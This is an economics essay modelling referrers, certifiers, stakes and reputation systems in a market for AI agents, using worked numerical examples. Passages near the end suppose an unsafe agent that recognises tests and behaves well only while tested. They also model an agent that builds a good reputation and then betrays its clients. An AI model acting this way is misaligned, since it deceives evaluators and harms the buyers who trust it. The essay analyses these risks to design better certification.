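Bribery tests a referrer's honesty more than friendship does, because an unsafe provider can pay a lot for a false vouch. Safi describes a model by Karlan and colleagues in which a weak applicant can bribe friends for a recommendation. The applicant will pay at most what the job is worth to them, so an employer can believe the friends only if their relationship with the employer is worth more than that. In this model, everyone learns after the hire whether the applicant is weak, so a false recommendation is always discovered.

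A false vouch for an AI agent may never come to light, so the condition has to include the chance that it does. A referrer has no reason to lie if

payment for a false vouch ≤ chance of being found out × (stake + value of future business).

Future business counts as well as the stake, because buyers stop listening to a referrer they have caught lying.

In the AI example, a buyer who thinks a referred agent has a 75% chance of being safe will pay up to 77.5. An unsafe agent costs 20 to supply, so its provider can offer the referrer up to 57.5 per contract. An unsafe agent fails in 1 of every 100 contracts. If the referrer vouches for a single contract and has no future business to lose, its stake must be at least 57.5/0.01, or 5,750. If it expects future referrals to bring profits worth 2,000, a stake of 3,750 is enough.

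A stake of 5,750 on a contract worth 77.5 would rarely be practical. But one stake can cover many contracts if the referrer forfeits all of it at the first failure. With 100 contracts, an unsafe provider could pay the referrer up to 5,750 for a false vouch. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4%, so the stake must be at least 5,750/0.634, or about 9,070. That is about 91 per contract.

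| Contracts covered by one stake | Chance of at least one failure | Largest possible bribe | Stake needed | Stake per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 57.5 | 5,750 | 5,750 |
| 10 | 10% | 575 | 6,010 | 601 |
| 100 | 63% | 5,750 | 9,070 | 91 |
| 300 | 95% | 17,250 | 18,140 | 60 |

The stake per contract falls because each contract puts the whole stake at risk. The stake per contract can't fall below 57.5, the bribe for one contract. After a failure the referrer has no stake left, so buyers should ignore its vouches until it puts up a new stake.

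The same calculation applies to a provider's own guarantee, which is why an unsafe provider needed to have at least 4,000 to lose at a price of 60. A referrer's stake is useful when the referrer has more money than the provider, is likely to stay in business longer, or is easier to make keep its promise.

### Why incident reports matter

The stake per contract falls from 5,750 to 91 only if somebody sees all 100 contracts. If 100 buyers each know only about their own contract, each needs a separate stake of 5,750, for a total of 575,000. With a shared register of failures, one stake of 9,070 covers all 100 contracts.

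The register also has to link failures to the referrer. If half of the failures go unreported or can't be traced to the agent, the stake needed for 100 contracts rises to about 14,600. If only one in ten is traced, it rises to about 60,400, and if none are, no stake is large enough. The "hit piece" about Scott Shambaugh shows how tracing can fail, since the person who claimed to own the agent stayed anonymous.

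Fast reporting also helps. Suppose the contracts run one after another, and buyers drop the agent as soon as they hear of a failure. An unsafe agent then completes about 63 contracts on average instead of 100, so the most its provider could pay for a false vouch falls to about 3,650. A stake of 5,750 is now enough, however many contracts follow.

A large stake can discourage reporting, though. A referrer about to lose 9,070 would pay the harmed buyer almost that much to stay quiet. If the forfeited stake goes to the buyer instead of the registry, the buyer has no financial reason to accept a smaller bribe. But buyers would then have a reason to invent failures, so someone independent would have to check their claims.

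### Referrers with little to lose

Many referrers could not afford these stakes. A referrer with 1,000 to lose has no reason to accept a bribe below about 634 to lie about 100 contracts, but an unsafe provider can offer nine times that amount.

One option is to have a richer party guarantee payment if the referrer is at fault. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, note that various US states require mortgage brokers to have a minimum net worth or post a surety bond. If the broker is at fault, the bond company pays first, and regulations then require it to recover the money from the broker. A bond gives buyers a solvent party to claim from, but the bond company then has to judge whether the referrer is honest. It may judge this better than a buyer could, because it can inspect the referrer's records and spread the cost over many contracts.

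A bonus for good referrals may be enough to outweigh friendship, but it is too expensive a defence against bribery. Unlike a stake, it requires no money from the referrer up front. Suppose a referrer can recommend either a safe agent or an unsafe one, and receives a bonus if all 100 contracts finish cleanly. A safe agent always earns the referrer the bonus, and an unsafe one does so 37% of the time. To outweigh a bribe of 5,750, the bonus would have to be about 9,070, the same size as the stake. But an honest referrer gets its stake back, whereas somebody has to pay the bonus every time a referrer recommends a safe agent. That would cost 91 per contract, more than twice the combined gain of 40 that the buyer and provider get from a contract with a safe agent.

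The prospect of future business is not enough to keep a new referrer honest. In Câmara and colleagues' model, an adviser gains privately if the firm hires its candidate. It always recommends a good candidate, and recommends a weak one if its private gain is large enough. Câmara and colleagues assume that an adviser with a better reputation loses more by lying. Advisers with good reputations therefore lie less and their reputations tend to rise, while those with poor reputations lie more and sink further. They call this a "reputation trap". A registry that relied on reputation alone would have trouble admitting honest newcomers, so it might require a larger cash stake from them and reduce it as their record grows.

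In their model, advisers lie less to firms with access to strong outside candidates, because a false recommendation is less likely to get the candidate hired. By the same logic, buyers of AI agents would get the least honest referrals when they have few good alternatives.

An AI agent that recommends other agents owns nothing it could forfeit, so the stake has to come from a person or a firm. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that publish scientific papers. If an agent runs on a proprietary model, a qualified human must sign its development history and loses reputation if that record later proves false or seriously incomplete. The design has no test results yet, and Dogah treats collusion between the signer and the agent's provider as an open problem. The honesty condition suggests that collusion is hard to rule out because reputation on a platform is worth only what it brings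 its owner later, and a bribe can exceed that.

### When large stakes deter honest referrers

Honest referrers can also lose their stakes, because they make mistakes. Suppose a referrer vouches in good faith for an agent with a 75% chance of being safe. Over 100 contracts, the referrer has about a 16% chance of forfeiting its stake of 9,070. Its expected loss is 14.4 per contract, so it will not vouch for a fee below that. A safe provider selling at 77.5 earns only 17.5 after costs, so it can pay this fee but keeps just 3.1.

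The arrangement fails if the referrer is right less than 72% of the time, because a safe provider then cannot afford the fee. Without a stake, 56% was enough for trade. The fee is also too high if the 100 contracts are with 100 different agents, each 75% likely to be safe. The referrer then has a 22% chance of losing the stake, so it would need a fee of about 20 per contract.

Giving the forfeited stake to the harmed buyer removes much of this problem. For a single contract with an agent that has a 75% chance of being safe, the buyer will now pay more, up to 96.7, because it expects some compensation if the agent fails. The higher price also allows a larger bribe, so the stake has to rise to about 7,670. The referrer needs a fee of 19.2, and the safe provider keeps 17.5, as much as with no stake. This arrangement comes close to insurance sold with a certificate, and it assumes that the referrer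 does not mind a small risk of a large loss. A person or small firm usually would mind, and would ask for more than 19.2 or refuse to vouch.

### Commissions and kickbacks

Providers often pay referrers openly, so a payment does not by itself show that a referral is false. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, two firms each pay an adviser a commission for selling their product. The adviser knows the probability q that product A suits the customer better than product B. It also loses w if the customer buys the less suitable product, because of a fine, lost future business or professional concern for the customer. If the commissions are f_A and f_B, the adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

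1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. Suppose instead that A pays 30, B pays 10, and the adviser values recommending the suitable product over the unsuitable one at w. If w is 100, the adviser recommends A whenever it has at least a 40% chance of being the suitable product, so some customers get A even though B would probably suit them better. If w is only 20, everyone gets A.

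Firms pay higher commissions when advisers care less about whether a product suits the customer, because commissions then influence the advice more. But if both firms have the same costs, they pay the same commission and the advice stays unbiased, however large the payments are. If one firm has lower costs, it pays a higher commission and sells more. Up to a point this is efficient, because more customers buy the product that costs less to supply.

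Disclosure reduces commissions because customers will pay less for a firm's product if they see that it has raised its commission. The effect is greater for the firm with lower costs, which therefore loses sales. This makes the market less efficient if advisers care a great deal about suitability, because that firm was already selling too little, but more efficient if they care little, because it was selling too much. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says that competition through commissions "adds efficiency", though disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

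The case against disclosure is much weaker for unsafe AI agents. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the products suit different buyers, and the lower-cost firm uses fewer resources. The provider of an unsafe agent saves money by shifting costs onto the buyer or other people. At a price of 77.5, a safe provider can pay a commission of at most 17.5, so a buyer who knows the costs and sees a larger commission can infer that the agent is unsafe. An unsafe provider would have to hide any commission above 17.5, so a disclosure rule works only if somebody can detect kickbacks.

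Commissions from safe providers can help keep a referrer honest. Suppose a referrer can recommend only one agent, and a safe provider offers its entire profit of 17.5 as a commission. Taking a bribe of 57.5 then earns the referrer only 40 more than an honest referral, so the stake needed for one contract falls from 5,750 to 4,000. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a safe provider would want to keep some profit.

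### Experts who pass on their worst cases

Some referrers could do the work themselves and choose which jobs to give away. *Referrals* (Garicano and Santos, 2004) studies experts, such as lawyers, who learn what a case is worth before deciding whether to keep it. Every expert prefers to keep the valuable cases and refer the rest. This division of work is efficient when the referrer is the more skilled expert, and a fixed price per referral achieves it. When the referrer is less skilled, the valuable cases should go to the other expert, but no fixed price achieves this, because any price high enough to make the referrer give up a valuable case would also make them pass on the bad ones.

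The referrer can instead take a share of the income from the case. This makes it willing to refer good cases, but the expert who receives the case keeps only part of the income and so puts in less effort. Garicano and Santos find that a partnership, in which experts agree beforehand how to divide cases and income, can support referrals that the open market cannot. But partners often put less effort into the cases they keep.

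Grassi and Ma (2016), in *Information acquisition, referral, and organization*, find a similar problem when experts differ in cost. Suppose each client pays 100. An easy case costs the first expert 20 and the second 30, and a complicated case costs the first 80 and the second 70. The first expert can sell its complicated cases, because it would earn only 20 from each and the second earns 30. The second expert should refer its easy cases to the first, but it earns 70 from each and will not sell one for less. At that price it would also sell its complicated cases. The first expert cannot tell which kind it is getting, so it refuses to buy, and the second expert keeps all its cases.

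An AI agent that passes part of its work to another agent could cause the same problem. Its provider may set it to keep the simple tasks and send out those most likely to go wrong, which would make the other agent's failure rate look worse than it should. A fair record of failures would have to account for the difficulty of each task.

Grassi and Ma show that an organization can restore efficient referrals by making the referring expert bear the costs of the expert who does the work. But the expert who does the work then has no reason to keep those costs down. Stakes have the same weakness if a referrer pays for every failure and the agent's provider pays for none. The referrer will choose carefully, but the provider will have less reason to keep the agent safe.

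### Making peers choose one another

Joint liability gives providers themselves a reason to choose safe partners. Lenders in poor countries have used it with borrowers who have no property to pledge. Each member of a group owes part of any debt that another member fails to repay. The economist Maitreesh Ghatak showed in papers from 1999 and 2000 that this can sort borrowers by risk, even if the lender cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones, as long as the borrowers know each other well.

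Suppose safe borrowers repay 90% of the time and risky ones 60%, and a borrower who succeeds owes 20 if their partner fails. Everyone prefers a safe partner. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 0.9 × 0.3 × 20, or 5.4, on average. It saves a risky borrower only 3.6, because risky borrowers are more often unable to pay anything themselves. A risky borrower therefore cannot offer a safe one enough to make up for the added risk, so safe borrowers pair with each other.

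Risky borrowers can still pair up among themselves, so the lender has to offer a choice of terms that separates safe pairs from risky ones. Suppose one loan charges 2 less in interest than the other but adds 10 to the joint liability. Each borrower in a safe pair saves 1.8 in expected interest and expects to pay 0.9 more for the partner's failures, so safe pairs take this loan. Each borrower in a risky pair would save 1.2 and pay 2.4 more, so risky pairs choose the other loan.

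A registry of AI agents could charge lower fees to groups of providers that accept more liability for each other's failures. This would work only if providers knew how safe each other's agents were, but they often know little about a competitor's testing. They would also need enough money to pay when a partner's agent failed. If the agents shared a base model, they could all fail at once, leaving no provider able to pay for the others.

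## Models of certifiers who are paid for their verdicts

A referrer may need a large stake partly because it vouches too rarely to have much future business to lose. A firm that regularly judges agents has far more future business at risk, but it is usually paid by the providers it judges, which can give it reasons to reveal little or to lie.

### Why a specialist can be worth trusting

*Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) studies middlemen who know more about quality than ordinary buyers do. In a fairly general model of bargaining with adverse selection, adding such a middleman can raise total welfare in every equilibrium. Middlemen who trade often can spread the cost of judging quality over many sales, and they lose more if buyers stop trusting them.

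The nearest equivalent for AI agents is a marketplace that resells them under its own name. Suppose one sells 10,000 contracts a year at a profit of 5 each. The 299 trials that would expose most unsafe agents cost 17,940, or about 1.8 per contract. If the marketplace secretly replaced a safe agent with an unsafe one, it could save up to 40 per contract. The first failure would come after 100 contracts on average, so the marketplace would gain about 4,000 before buyers found out, but it would risk losing its profit of 50,000 a year. A marketplace that sold only 500 contracts a year would risk 2,500 a year for the same gain, so it might make the switch.

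Middlemen can also keep producers careful. Biglaiser and Friedman (1994), in *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality*, found that middlemen reduce moral hazard by dropping bad producers.

But a middleman's expertise can discourage sellers from investing in quality. In *Middlemen*, Biglaiser and Li (2018) let the seller choose how much effort to put into quality. The seller makes the least effort if the middleman judges quality perfectly or if there are many middlemen. In the first case, this is probably because buyers assume anything the middleman turned down is bad. The provider of a safe agent then has nowhere else to sell it, so the middleman can offer barely more than the provider's running costs, and the provider never recovers what it already spent making the agent safe.

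### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal little

A certifier sells only its verdict and can choose how much information the verdict contains. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a certifier with no rivals may do best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

Suppose products cost nothing to make and their worth to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A certifier that reveals each product's exact worth earns the most by charging a fee of 25. Sellers of products worth more than 50 pay the fee, and the rest sell their products uncertified for 25, the average worth of uncertified products. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per product on the market.

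Now suppose the certifier gives every applicant the same certificate, so buyers learn almost nothing from it. They expect a certified product to be worth 50, and an uncertified one to be worth nothing because only the seller of the worst product would go without a certificate. Every seller will therefore pay up to 50, and the certifier earns four times as much.

In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain which assumptions produce this result. Every product in Lizzeri's model would sell anyway, so information changes who gets the money but not the total gain. The certifier also has to charge the same fee whatever its verdict. If it could charge more for better verdicts, full disclosure would be just as profitable.

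The first assumption fails for unsafe agents, which cost more to supply than they are worth. Suppose 70% of agents are safe, so buyers pay 73 for an agent of unknown type. Safe agents cost 60 to supply, so a certifier that passed every agent could charge at most 13 per contract. If it passed only safe agents, buyers would pay 100 for each and the certifier could charge 40. It would then earn an average of 28 per agent, counting those it rejected, instead of 13, so it would choose to reveal which agents are safe.

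Lizzeri's result matters more when buyers are comparing agents that are all worth buying. A buyer may want to know whether an agent fails in 1 contract in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but a monopoly certifier may earn more by passing both. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that when sellers choose their quality, even a monopoly certifier gives them some reason to improve it, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

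*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that uninformative certificates have one advantage. If every verdict is the same, nobody will pay a bribe for a better one.

### Why honesty needs high fees

Lizzeri's certifier reveals little but does not lie. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when a certifier that could take bribes will stay honest. Products are again worth between 0 and 100, and a new seller arrives in each period. Buyers learn a product's true worth after using it and never again trust a certifier they have caught lying.

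At a fee of 25, the seller of a worthless product gets 25 without a certificate and 100 with a false top verdict, so it will pay a bribe of up to 75. If inspections cost nothing, an honest certifier earns 12.5 per seller on average. Its future business must therefore be worth at least as much as the profit from six average sellers. In general, the certifier stays honest if

largest bribe ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average profit per seller,

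where δ (delta) is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth nine average sellers, which is enough. If δ is below about 0.857, it is worth less than six, and the certifier would take the bribe.

Strausz finds that a certifier may need to charge more than its profit-maximizing fee in order to stay honest. At a fee of about 29, fewer sellers buy certificates, so the uncertified products are better on average and sell for 29 instead of 25. The seller of a worthless product then gains only 71 from a false verdict. The certifier's average profit per seller falls very slightly, to 12.1, but its future business now has to be worth the profit from only 5.8 sellers to keep it honest.

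A single certifier is also easier to keep honest. With δ at 0.9, two certifiers that share the sellers equally each have future business equal to that of only 4.5 average sellers, but each could still collect a full bribe from one seller, so no fee would keep them honest. Strausz finds that price competition therefore ends with one certifier serving the whole market at the lowest fee that keeps it honest, which is about 13 in this example.

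The same reasoning explains why sellers use an outside certifier. A producer that rarely sells has little reputation to lose, while a certifier could lose the future business of many producers. If inspections are free and a bribe is worth as much to the certifier as it costs the seller, the certifier has the advantage once three or more producers take turns selling.

In the AI example, low fees quickly become dangerous. Suppose one certificate covers 1,000 contracts and testing an agent costs 17,940. If buyers pay 100 for certified agents, an unsafe provider gains 80,000 from a false certificate and could pay up to that much as a bribe. After 1,000 contracts, a failure will almost certainly have revealed that the certificate was false.

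| Fee for an honest certificate | Certifier's profit after testing | Future certificates needed to outweigh the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 22,060 | 4 |
| 30,000 | 12,060 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 2,060 | 39 |

If failures are rarer, the certifier needs much more future business to make refusing a bribe worthwhile. Suppose an unsafe agent fails in only 1 contract in 10,000 but causes a loss of 900,000 when it does, so the expected loss is still 90 per contract. The chance of a failure within 1,000 contracts is then about 9.5%, and the certifier's future business must be worth about 840,000 to outweigh the same bribe. Of Strausz's assumptions, the one that fits AI safety worst is that buyers always discover a false verdict.

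A certifier can also cheat by skipping its tests. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that ran 40,000 unreliable tests for the cattle disease BSE, mainly to cut costs. The government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle.

Rules meant to keep certifiers independent can also weaken their incentive to be honest. After the accounting firm Andersen approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, a 2002 US law separated auditing from consulting. This closed off one way to pay hidden bribes, but Strausz warns that it also reduced the future profits an auditor would lose by lying. A ban on AI evaluators selling other services to providers would involve the same trade-off.

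### When providers can shop for a verdict

Competition causes a different problem when sellers can hide bad verdicts. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modeled this in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), after many highly rated financial products collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In their model, each rating agency examines an investment and shows the seller its proposed rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors understand this arrangement, while others take published ratings at face value.

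Suppose two certifiers work independently, and each passes 75% of safe AI agents and 25% of unsafe ones. If providers approach both and publish only the passes, the share of unsafe agents with at least one pass rises from 25% to about 44%. With five certifiers, it would be about 76%.

A trusting buyer who sees one passing verdict thinks the agent has a 75% chance of being safe and will pay 77.5. But if both certifiers examined the agent and only one passed it, the chance is 50%, because safe and unsafe agents are equally likely to get one pass and one fail. The agent is then worth 55 on average. A careful buyer would work this out from the missing verdict, but only if they knew that both certifiers had examined the agent.

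In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies can also lie. An agency inflates its rating if the fee is larger than the business it expects to lose by lying. That expected loss is smaller when the investment is less likely to fail and expose the lie. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when failures are rarer and more investors are trusting, and for large or regular clients. A new AI market with few recorded failures and many inexperienced buyers resembles a boom in both respects.

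In the model of Bolton and colleagues, one rating agency often produces a better outcome than two, even though two ratings could give investors more information. Lizzeri's result is more favourable to competition, partly because his certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose, while the agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model do not.

They consider three remedies. If sellers pay before they see the rating, the agency no longer needs to flatter them to get its fee. Sellers could still hide bad ratings, so publication has to be compulsory. An agency that has already been paid may do careless work, so someone may need to check its methods. For AI agents, a registry could record every examination before it starts, so that buyers could see which verdicts were missing. But a provider could still informally ask certifiers what they were likely to find.

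Charging every applicant in advance also discourages weak ones. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) models candidates who are unsure of their own quality and pay for a test only if they pass a first check. Suppose the test costs 40, a pass is worth 100, and safe agents always pass while unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. With no first check, a provider applies if it thinks its agent has at least a 33% chance of being safe. If a free first check passes 75% of safe agents and 25% of unsafe ones, the provider applies if it thinks that chance is above 14%, because it pays for the test only if its agent passes the check. Koren shows that the weaker applicants can make the final selection less accurate than it would be without the first check.

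### Whether the buyer or the seller should pay

Stahl and Strausz conclude that if certifiers are honest and seek profit, it is safer for sellers to pay them than for buyers to, even though buyers want the truth. When sellers pay, buyers learn something even from the absence of a certificate, because a good seller would have bought one. Buyers can't make that inference when they pay for certification themselves, so they learn nothing about a product that hasn't been examined.

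Suppose a good product is worth 100 and costs 60 to make, a poor one is worth 20 and costs nothing, and 40% of products are good. If nobody can certify quality, buyers will pay at most 52, the value of an average product, and good sellers leave because that is less than their cost. If sellers can buy certificates, the certifier charges 40 and only good sellers pay. Buyers offer 20 for anything uncertified. Every product sells, and the average gain per product is 28, ignoring the cost of inspection.

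If buyers pay for inspections instead, good sellers ask 60, and two-thirds of poor sellers ask the same, hoping nobody will check. A buyer who sees a price of 60 has an even chance of getting a good product and will pay up to 20 for an inspection. In equilibrium, buyers inspect two-thirds of the products at that price and refuse the poor ones they find. About 27% of all products therefore go unsold, and the average gain falls to 22.7.

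The certifier sells the most inspections when buyers are most uncertain, so it sets a fee that keeps them uncertain. Even so, it earns only 10.7 per product on the market by charging buyers, compared with 16 by charging sellers. This difference may help explain why most commercial certifiers charge sellers.

Subsidized certifiers are an exception. If inspections were free to buyers in this example, they would need to check only 80% of the products sold at the high price to deter sellers of poor products from charging it, whereas seller-paid certification inspects every good product. If inspections are expensive, that saving makes buyer certification the better system. Stahl and Strausz cite Consumer Reports in the US, Which? in the UK and Stiftung Warentest in Germany, which test products for consumers and receive grants, donations or public money.

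Their case for seller payment assumes that certifiers are honest. They argue that a seller of low-quality products would want to bribe a certifier no matter who pays the official fee, and that rating agencies should switch to charging investors only if seller payment makes corruption much worse. The model of Bolton and colleagues shows how seller payment could do so, because an agency that is paid only for published ratings has a reason to favour its client even without a secret bribe.

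Sellers can pay for certification without choosing the certifier, though. In Stahl and Strausz's model, the useful information comes from the seller's decision to apply, which doesn't require the seller to choose the certifier. A registry could let AI providers decide whether to apply, charge each applicant a fixed fee and assign the certifier itself. Providers could then no longer reward a lenient certifier with more work. A field trial with auditors has tested this idea.

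### Advertised skills as a market for lemons

AI agents increasingly choose other agents by reading descriptions that the providers wrote. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents list their skills and call on each other's, but a listing contains no measure of how well the agent performs. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to these listings. A poor agent can publish the same description as a good one at no cost, so providers gain nothing by investing in reliability.

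In Mittal's model, a credential can separate good providers from poor ones if it costs a poor provider enough. Let g be the gain from passing as good, h the cost of the credential to a good provider, and h + c its cost to a poor one. Good providers get the credential if h is at most g, and poor ones stay away if h + c is more than g. If the credential costs good providers nothing, the condition is c > g, meaning that keeping up a false claim must cost more than it brings in. The cost can come from tests, lost reputation or a forfeited stake.

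Mittal assumes that safe and unsafe providers gain the same amount from a certificate, but unsafe agents are cheaper to supply. In the AI example, a certificate that raises the price to 100 brings a safe provider 40 per contract and an unsafe one 80. For only safe providers to seek it, the certificate must therefore cost them at most 40 and cost unsafe providers more than 80.

The exam that 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones pass can screen out unsafe providers even if retakes are allowed. If each attempt costs 10 per contract covered, a safe provider pays about 11 on average to pass, while an unsafe one would pay 100. If the fee falls to 5, the unsafe provider pays only 50 on average and will keep trying until it passes.

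Mittal also ran a simulation in which good providers succeeded at 92% of tasks and poor ones at 55%. Without credentials, almost every provider stopped investing in reliability. When false claims were unprofitable, investment recovered. The simulation used no real AI agents, so it illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

Reliability matters more when agents pass work to each other. In one of Mittal's examples, a planning agent asks a second agent to extract the obligations from a contract. That agent asks a third to summarize clauses, and the third asks a fourth to resolve cross-references. If each of the three helpers is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). A check that caught half the errors at each step would raise this to 79%.

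If the errors are not independent, the chance that all three are right could be anywhere from 55%, if the errors never coincide, to 85%, if they always do. Similarly, the longer a chain of certified agents is, the less likely it is that all of them are safe. If three certified agents each have an independent 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 73%.

### Checks that others can rerun

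Mittal would counter dishonesty by making certifiers publish evidence. Each certifier, which Mittal calls an attester, would run a public test and sign a full record of it, including the seed (a number that fixes the test's random choices), so that anyone could rerun the test. The records would go into a public log that allows no deletions, modelled on the logs that expose false security certificates for websites. An attester could also post a bond, and buyers would trust it less if its predictions did not match the buyers' own results.

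Rerunning a sample of tasks could work well for checking claims about ordinary skills. Suppose an attester claims that an agent succeeds at 92% of tasks when the true figure is 55%. A buyer could rerun 20 tasks and accept the claim if the agent succeeds at 17 or more. An agent as good as claimed would pass this test about 93% of the time, while one that succeeds at 55% of tasks would pass about 0.5% of the time.

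The same 20 tasks reveal little about safety. An agent that fails in 1 contract in 100 has an 82% chance of completing all 20 without a failure. A useful rerun for this agent takes about 300 trials and costs as much as the original test. For an agent that fails in 1 contract in 10,000, a useful rerun takes about 30,000 trials and costs 1.8 million. Buyers would not discover a wrong attester any faster from their own results.

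Spot checks can catch an attester that made up its entire record, if the agent gives the same answers when rerun. But an attester could run all 299 trials and alter only the failures. An unsafe agent would fail about three times, and a buyer who reran 20 random trials would have only a 19% chance of finding an altered record. Many agents also give varying answers or run on servers the provider controls, so a different result from them does not prove fraud.

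Without altering anything, an attester could keep restarting the test with new seeds until it got 299 successes in a row. With an unsafe agent, this would take about 1,900 trials on average and cost about 38,000 at 20 per trial. That is less than half the 80,000 that the provider would gain from a certificate covering 1,000 contracts. The published record would be genuine, and anyone who reran it would get the same result. Mittal admits that a log cannot reveal biased choices of tests. To prevent this particular trick, attesters could announce every run before it starts and let someone else pick the seed.

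Reruns are weakest against an agent that recognises the test. Suppose half of all agents are safe, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. A clean run of 299 trials raises the probability that an agent is safe from 50% to only 66%, compared with 95% if no agent could recognise the test. More reruns can never raise that probability above 67%, because unsafe agents that recognise the test pass every time. Trade in this example needs a probability of 56%, so such a test could still be enough here, but not in a market where only a fifth of agents are safe.

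Public tests make recognition easier, because providers can study them and train their agents to pass. Secret tests avoid this, but outsiders can't rerun them, and Mittal accepts that the trust problem then returns in full. As a compromise, the attester could publish a digital fingerprint of its tests in advance and release the tests when the certificate expires. Outsiders could then confirm that the tests had not changed, but they would need access to the old version of the agent to repeat the results.

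Mittal would also discard old evidence whenever a provider changes the underlying model. Retesting for safety would require paying for another 299 trials, so an agent whose model changes every month would need about 450 contracts a month to cover the cost.

Checks that others can rerun are more useful for limits that do not depend on how the agent chooses to behave. For example, an attester can check that an agent has no permission to send payments, or that the payment system rejects any transfer a person has not approved. Others can repeat such a check after every update with little effort, and an agent that recognises the check cannot change the result by behaving well.

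## Models of trust networks in which identities are cheap

Where anyone can open an account for free, one person can run a thousand accounts that pass as independent, and can close any account that gets a bad name. Computer scientists call these false identities Sybils. The models so far rule them out by assuming that each endorser is a separate party and that a provider caught selling an unsafe agent cannot escape its record.

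### How false identities defeat a count of vouches

Two of the independent endorsers described earlier raise even odds that an agent is safe to 9 to 1, and ten would raise them to about 59,000 to 1. But if accounts are free, an unsafe provider can open ten and vouch for its agent with each. It can then get ten vouches every time, and a safe provider can't get them more often than that, so ten vouches are no evidence of safety. Requiring a hundred makes things worse, because honest providers will run out of endorsers long before a dishonest one runs out of accounts.

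Giving more weight to endorsers with good records does not solve the problem, because false accounts can build good records by vouching for each other. In a ring of 1,000 accounts, each can collect 999 vouches. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove) describes an eBay user who created 260 accounts, fabricated positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

Requiring a stake behind every vouch would stop an attacker from creating a thousand false endorsers, because each would need its own stake. It would also exclude many honest endorsers who could not afford one.

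### Why a bad name can be dropped

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much a community loses when its members can change names for free. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

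When names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the last round and cooperate with everyone else, so they have no incentive to cheat. This fails when names are free, because a cheater can collect the extra payoff of 1 and return in the next round as a newcomer. Members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any act of cheating, but then one mistake or one vandal would end all cooperation.

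A community can discourage members from starting over under new names by treating newcomers badly. Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they can expect better treatment later. If a tenth of members leave in each round, established members have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make a new name unattractive. Each member then loses about half of one round's gain over an average stay of ten rounds, so the community still achieves about 95% of what permanent names would allow. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. On real sites, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, or newcomers may have to send their goods first.

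For AI agents the dues would have to be large, because an unsafe agent can go a long time without failing. An unsafe provider earns 40 more per contract than a safe one, so if it changes its name after each failure, it gains about 4,000 per name on average. An entry fee of 4,000 would remove that gain. But even at a price of 100 per contract, a safe provider would need 100 contracts to earn the fee back, and one that expected fewer contracts would stay out.

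Friedman and Resnick point out the same weakness in entry fees. If rich members care a hundred times less about money than poor ones, a fee high enough to deter the rich from misbehaving will exclude the poor. Honest members would get a bond back, but a central authority would have to decide who forfeits it.

One proposal is to give each person a name that they can obtain only once in each community. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and certifies the name, using encryption so that it does not learn which name it has certified. Members distrust anyone without such a name, and full cooperation becomes possible again. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to a person or firm, because software is easy to copy. The intermediary would also have to detect when one owner sets up several companies.

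### When a good reputation is worth betraying

A provider can also build a good reputation in order to exploit it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital with a level (how good the ratings are) and a depth (how much history supports them). Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business buyers entrust to the agent. In the paper's numerical example, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and depth, so an agent with perfect ratings but a depth of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume.

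In each period, the agent either works honestly or betrays its clients. If it works honestly, it earns a fee of 6% of the volume, less the cost of effort, and better work improves its future ratings. If it betrays them, it takes 70% of the volume at once, then pays a re-entry cost of 0.05 and starts again under a new name, with a level and depth of 0.01.

The comparison is simplest when reputation changes very slowly. Let θ (theta) be the share of the volume that betrayal takes, f the fee, and β the weight the agent gives to the next period compared with the present one. Betrayal becomes more tempting as reputation grows if

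θ(1 − β) > f.

Each extra unit of business adds θ to the proceeds of betrayal and f/(1 − β) in future fees to the value of staying honest forever. If β is 0.95, those fees are worth 1.2, compared with 0.7 from betrayal, and the agent stays honest whatever its reputation. If β is 0.9, they are worth only 0.6, and the agent betrays its clients only when its volume is above about 0.45 of the maximum. At the maximum volume, honesty is worth 0.6, while betrayal is worth about 0.655 after the re-entry cost, including what the agent earns later under its new name. Buyers who choose the agent with the best reputation would then be choosing the one that gains most from cheating them.

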